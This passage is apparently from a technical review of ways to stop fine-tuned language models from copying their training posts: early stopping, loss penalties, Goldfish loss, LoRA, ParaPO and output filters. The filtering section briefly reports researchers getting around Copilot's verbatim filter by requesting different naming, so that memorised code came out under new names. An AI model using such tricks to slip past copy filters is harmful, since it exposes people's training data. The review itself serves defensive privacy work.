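| Chat logs | 4.87% | 4.54% | 4.32% | 3.55% | 2.90% |
| Code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 3.04% | 2.02% | 1.87% |
| Mathematics pages | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.45% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| Books | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0.003% | 0% | 0% |
| Web pages | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

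Removing the riskiest 10% had little effect on performance. Perplexity on unseen text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

Chat logs, the source closest to social media, improved least. In a separate test, the 10% of chat sequences ranked riskiest contained only 37% of the memorised ones. Duplicate counts predict memorised chat much better than the features used here, so removing duplicates is the better first step for a trainer working with posts. On chat, the classifier was also barely better than ranking sequences by the base model's perplexity, which needs no earlier run. With Qwen, the riskiest 1% contained 9.0% of the memorised sequences under the classifier and 7.7% under the perplexity ranking.

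The result for code is a reason to measure copying again after removing text. The riskiest 10% contained 86% of the memorised code in the separate test, so removing it should have left a rate of about 0.6%. The actual rate was three times as high, perhaps because the model memorised other sequences instead. A model trained for many epochs would also memorise far more than one trained for a single epoch, so removing a tenth of the corpus would prevent a smaller share of the memorisation.

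### Stopping before the copies appear

Stopping at the lowest validation loss is often too late, because many samples are memorised by then. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed propose a stopping rule based on partial copies. After each epoch, the trainer repeats their prefix test on the training samples and uses an n-gram score to measure partial matches as well as exact ones. The score is the percentage of four-, five- and six-token sequences in the true ending that also appear in the model's output, in any order. Training stops when the average score over the fine-tuning set exceeds 20%.

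A 20-token ending contains 48 sequences of four to six tokens: 17 of four, 16 of five and 15 of six. If the model gets only the first ten tokens right, 18 of these match (7 + 6 + 5), and the sample scores about 38. An average of 20 could mean that the model reproduces about seven consecutive tokens of every ending, or a fifth of the endings in full and nothing of the others.

The score works as a warning because it was usually well above the baseline in the epoch before a sample became fully memorised. Choosing the checkpoint by task score instead of validation perplexity also reduced memorisation but made perplexity much worse. The n-gram rule kept memorisation low with smaller losses on both measures. Averaged over six models, it cut the share of memorised samples from 18.4% to 8.3%, and the task score was 7.8 points below the untreated models' best.

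The threshold of 20 will need to change for tweets, because the test needs at least 32 tokens per sample and many tweets are shorter than that. A trainer can instead use shorter endings, compute the score on both training and held-out posts, and stop when the gap between them starts to widen. Checking several times per epoch also helps, since memorisation can rise steeply within one pass.

Trainers can avoid some copying without making the model perform worse. Previous work on classifiers had suggested that a trainer could stop anywhere in the stretch where validation loss is flat. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this stretch the "memorization only" phase and recommend stopping earlier.

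### Changing the loss

Slack and Al Moubayed also built their idea into the training itself, by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = λ × sum over n-grams g of [max(0, P(g) − P₀(g) − τ)]²

P(g) is the probability that the model being trained gives to a short run of tokens in the training text, and P₀(g) is the probability that the original base model gives it. The margin τ sets how far P(g) can exceed P₀(g) without a penalty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives each token of a four-token phrase a probability of 0.9, and the base model gives each token 0.4. Then P(g) is 0.66 and P₀(g) is 0.03, so with a margin of 0.1 the excess is 0.53. If the base model were already as confident, there would be no penalty, so the fine-tuned model can still use stock phrases the base model knows. The penalty falls on what fine-tuning has added. This method needs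 extra computation because the base model has to run alongside the one being trained.

They compared the penalty with an existing method called Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss. The model is never trained to predict those tokens, so when it reproduces a passage it may get one wrong, and the text after that can differ from the original.

| Method | Samples memorised | Loss in task score |
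|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 18.4% | – |
| Stopping by n-gram score | 8.3% | 7.8 points |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2 points |
| N-gram penalty | 5.5% | 5.0 points |

The penalty beat Goldfish loss on every model except Mistral 7B. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 40%" is relative to the stopping rule, and the average reduction is 34% relative to that rule and about 70% relative to the untreated models.

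Goldfish loss has the stronger record under heavy repetition. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes 8-billion-parameter models that saw book passages 128 times. With the standard loss, most outputs scored above 0.95 on ROUGE-L against the original. With Goldfish loss, which dropped only 2% of tokens, scores stayed below 0.4, and results on general benchmarks were comparable. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested Goldfish loss in continued training of 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia text, with half the tokens dropped. Exact copying fell to about the level of control text. It rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already learned the dropped tokens in pretraining. For the same reason, Goldfish loss would not prevent copying of an old copypasta that the base model already knows.

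Posts need a higher drop rate than books because they are shorter. At a drop rate of 2%, a 500-token passage has about ten dropped tokens, but 55% of 30-token posts have none. At 10%, only 4% of those posts have none.

The gaps must also fall in the same places in every epoch, or the model will be trained on each missing token in another pass. Goldfish loss ensures this by computing the gaps from the preceding tokens (50 in the version that *Apertus* describes). Changing one of those tokens moves the gaps, so the model can learn the tokens missing from one passage by training on a near-duplicate. Fine-tuning scripts that pack many tweets into one sequence and reshuffle them each epoch would cause the same failure, because most of the 50 preceding tokens would come from different tweets each time. Computing the gaps from a few tokens within the same post would avoid this.

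### Training fewer parameters

Another approach is to freeze most of the model. LoRA, the usual method, replaces the update to a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 16, it trains 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824.

Training only some of a model's parameters can make its training texts easier to identify. In the first comparison of such methods, Mireshghallah and colleagues varied which parameters they trained in their 20-epoch runs. On Wikipedia articles, at similar validation perplexity, their test identified 82% of the training texts when they trained only the head (the last layer, which produces the token probabilities), 19% when they fine-tuned the full model, and 15% to 17% when they trained adapters (small modules inserted between frozen layers). They suggest that the head leaks so much because it is large, at 38.6 million parameters,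 and sits right where the model predicts the next word.

Wang and Li found the reverse in the text that models generate. They prompted GPT-2 models of four sizes with only a start marker and generated 1,000 outputs from each. Full fine-tuning produced more plagiarism as models grew and as duplicates accumulated. Plagiarism stayed near zero with LoRA and "head-only" training, although the head-only runs also trained the last two transformer layers. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Wang and Li measured whether a model reproduces a text, while the other study measured whether the text leaves a detectable trace.

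Their result makes LoRA look better than it is, however. All methods were trained for ten epochs at the same learning rate, so the models did not fit the corpus equally well. The LoRA models' outputs were about as similar to the training papers as those of the base model before fine-tuning, which suggests that the LoRA models had also learned less of the papers' content and style.

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning methods after training each to a similar validation loss, mainly on the one-billion-parameter Pythia. It measured how often an attacker's test ranked a training text above an unseen one, where 0.5 is chance. On SAMSum, a set of messenger-style conversations, the strongest test scored 0.86 against LoRA and 1.00 against full fine-tuning, head-only training and prefix tuning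 (which trains vectors placed before the input). A weaker test, which needs only the public base model, scored 0.51 against LoRA and 0.94 against full fine-tuning. On text resembling the pretraining data, the strongest test scored 1.00 against every method.

The benchmark also covers differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training example by capping its gradient and adding noise. At a moderate setting, the strongest test still scored 0.69 against LoRA on SAMSum and 0.82 against full fine-tuning. LoRA also resisted the extraction of planted strings. The paper calls prefix tuning the most vulnerable method to extraction in one place and the least vulnerable in another. None of these tests counts copied posts, so they support LoRA as the safer choice but don't show how far it would lower a bot's copy rate.

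LoRA's drawbacks depend on the goal. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on medical questions. But *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, notes that LoRA models stay closer to the base model's knowledge, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. Staying close to the base model helps an assistant but hurts a bot meant to sound different from it.

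### Training the finished model not to copy

A trainer who already has a model that copies can train it further to avoid its memorised text. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, did this for text from pretraining:

1. Prompt the model with 64 tokens from each of a million web documents, and keep the 16,000 passages whose next 32 tokens it reproduces most closely.
2. Have a larger model paraphrase each passage.
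3. Train the model to prefer the paraphrase to the original.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the paraphrase relative to the original, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of book passages that the model could largely reproduce fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, and the share of web passages fell from 33.4% to 21.6%. Choosing passages that the model had memorised was essential, as the share of book passages fell only to 12.6% when the passages were chosen at random.

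The model also scored about 3 to 5 percentage points lower on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and its ability to quote famous books and poems on request fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. A variant of the method trained an instruction-tuned model on prompts that either allowed or forbade copying, and that model kept almost all its ability to quote when the prompt allowed it.

For a bot, ParaPO could use posts found with a prefix test as the memorised passages, but the method is untested on a fine-tuning corpus. The paraphrases come from a general-purpose model, so training the bot to prefer them could remove its slang along with the copying. ParaPO also reduced overlaps of eleven words far more than overlaps of five, which led Chen and colleagues to suspect that the model departs from a memorised text only after reproducing a long stretch of it. If so, a bot may copy a whole tweet before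 departing from it.

Newer methods avoid retraining the model. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026, *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*) adjust the network's internal activations only at tokens where a detector finds that the model is recalling training text. They report that this suppresses memorisation about as well as strong alternatives, using a tenth to a hundredth of the compute. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) adds a small compressing layer before the output head.

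### Filtering the outputs

A filter can block copied text before anyone sees it, without changing the model. Hartmann and colleagues describe a design that stores every n-gram of the training corpus in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports an item that was never stored. Whenever the next token would complete a stored n-gram, the program chooses another token.

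The main objection to exact filters, made in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), is that they let near-copies through. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with a training example. The researchers got around the block by asking for a different naming style, and the model produced the memorised code with new names. Copilot's output also sometimes got past the filter without any such request, when the prompt was text that occurs many times in public data.

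A filter that rejects only exact copies can let many near-copies through. For the invented 30-token reply in the discussion of decoding, it would remove 4% of the outputs under plain sampling, but about 39% of the rest would still be near-copies.

Filtering suits a social-media bot because its followers rarely try to extract anything, and even a few million posts are few enough to search with a near-verbatim rule, such as a ROUGE-L threshold with a minimum length. The objection to filtering is strongest when users try to defeat the filter and the corpus is too large for fuzzy matching. Rejecting the whole post and generating another is also better than changing one token, because a model blocked from using one word may still copy the rest of the joke.

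Rejecting copied posts takes more compute as the copy rate rises. At a copy rate of 5%, the program generates about 1.05 posts for each one it publishes, and at 95% it generates 20. The filter also needs a minimum length, because without one it would delete every "happy birthday" that members write themselves. Filtering protects only the outputs. Anyone who obtains the model's parameters can still recover the posts, so filtering is not enough for a model that its owner plans to release.

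### Less copying or a closer imitation

Training for fewer epochs reduces copying, but it also leaves the model sounding more like its base version. Hartmann and colleagues place copying and style imitation on one scale of generalisation, where repeating a string requires none and imitating a person's word choice and sentence structure requires some. Each training step pushes the model towards both, so no number of epochs gives all of the style without any copying.

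Later epochs can add more copying for less improvement on unseen posts. In an invented example, validation loss starts at 3.40 and falls to 3.00, 2.90, 2.88 and 2.88 over four epochs, while the copy rate rises to 0.2%, 0.8%, 3% and 7%. Stopping after the second epoch keeps 96% of the improvement in validation loss, with a copy rate nearly three-quarters lower than after the third. Validation loss is only a rough measure of style, because a community's voice may depend on a few rare words that barely affect the average.

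Readers or a classifier can judge style more directly, but copied posts raise the score, so the trainer should have them judge only posts that pass the copy filter. If the later checkpoint no longer sounds better than the earlier one, its advantage came from copying.

Adding posts helps more than training for another epoch, but someone imitating a single account may have no more posts to add. In that case, a sensible approach is to train for one or two epochs with LoRA, add epochs only while the filtered outputs keep sounding more like the account, and leave the near-verbatim filter on.
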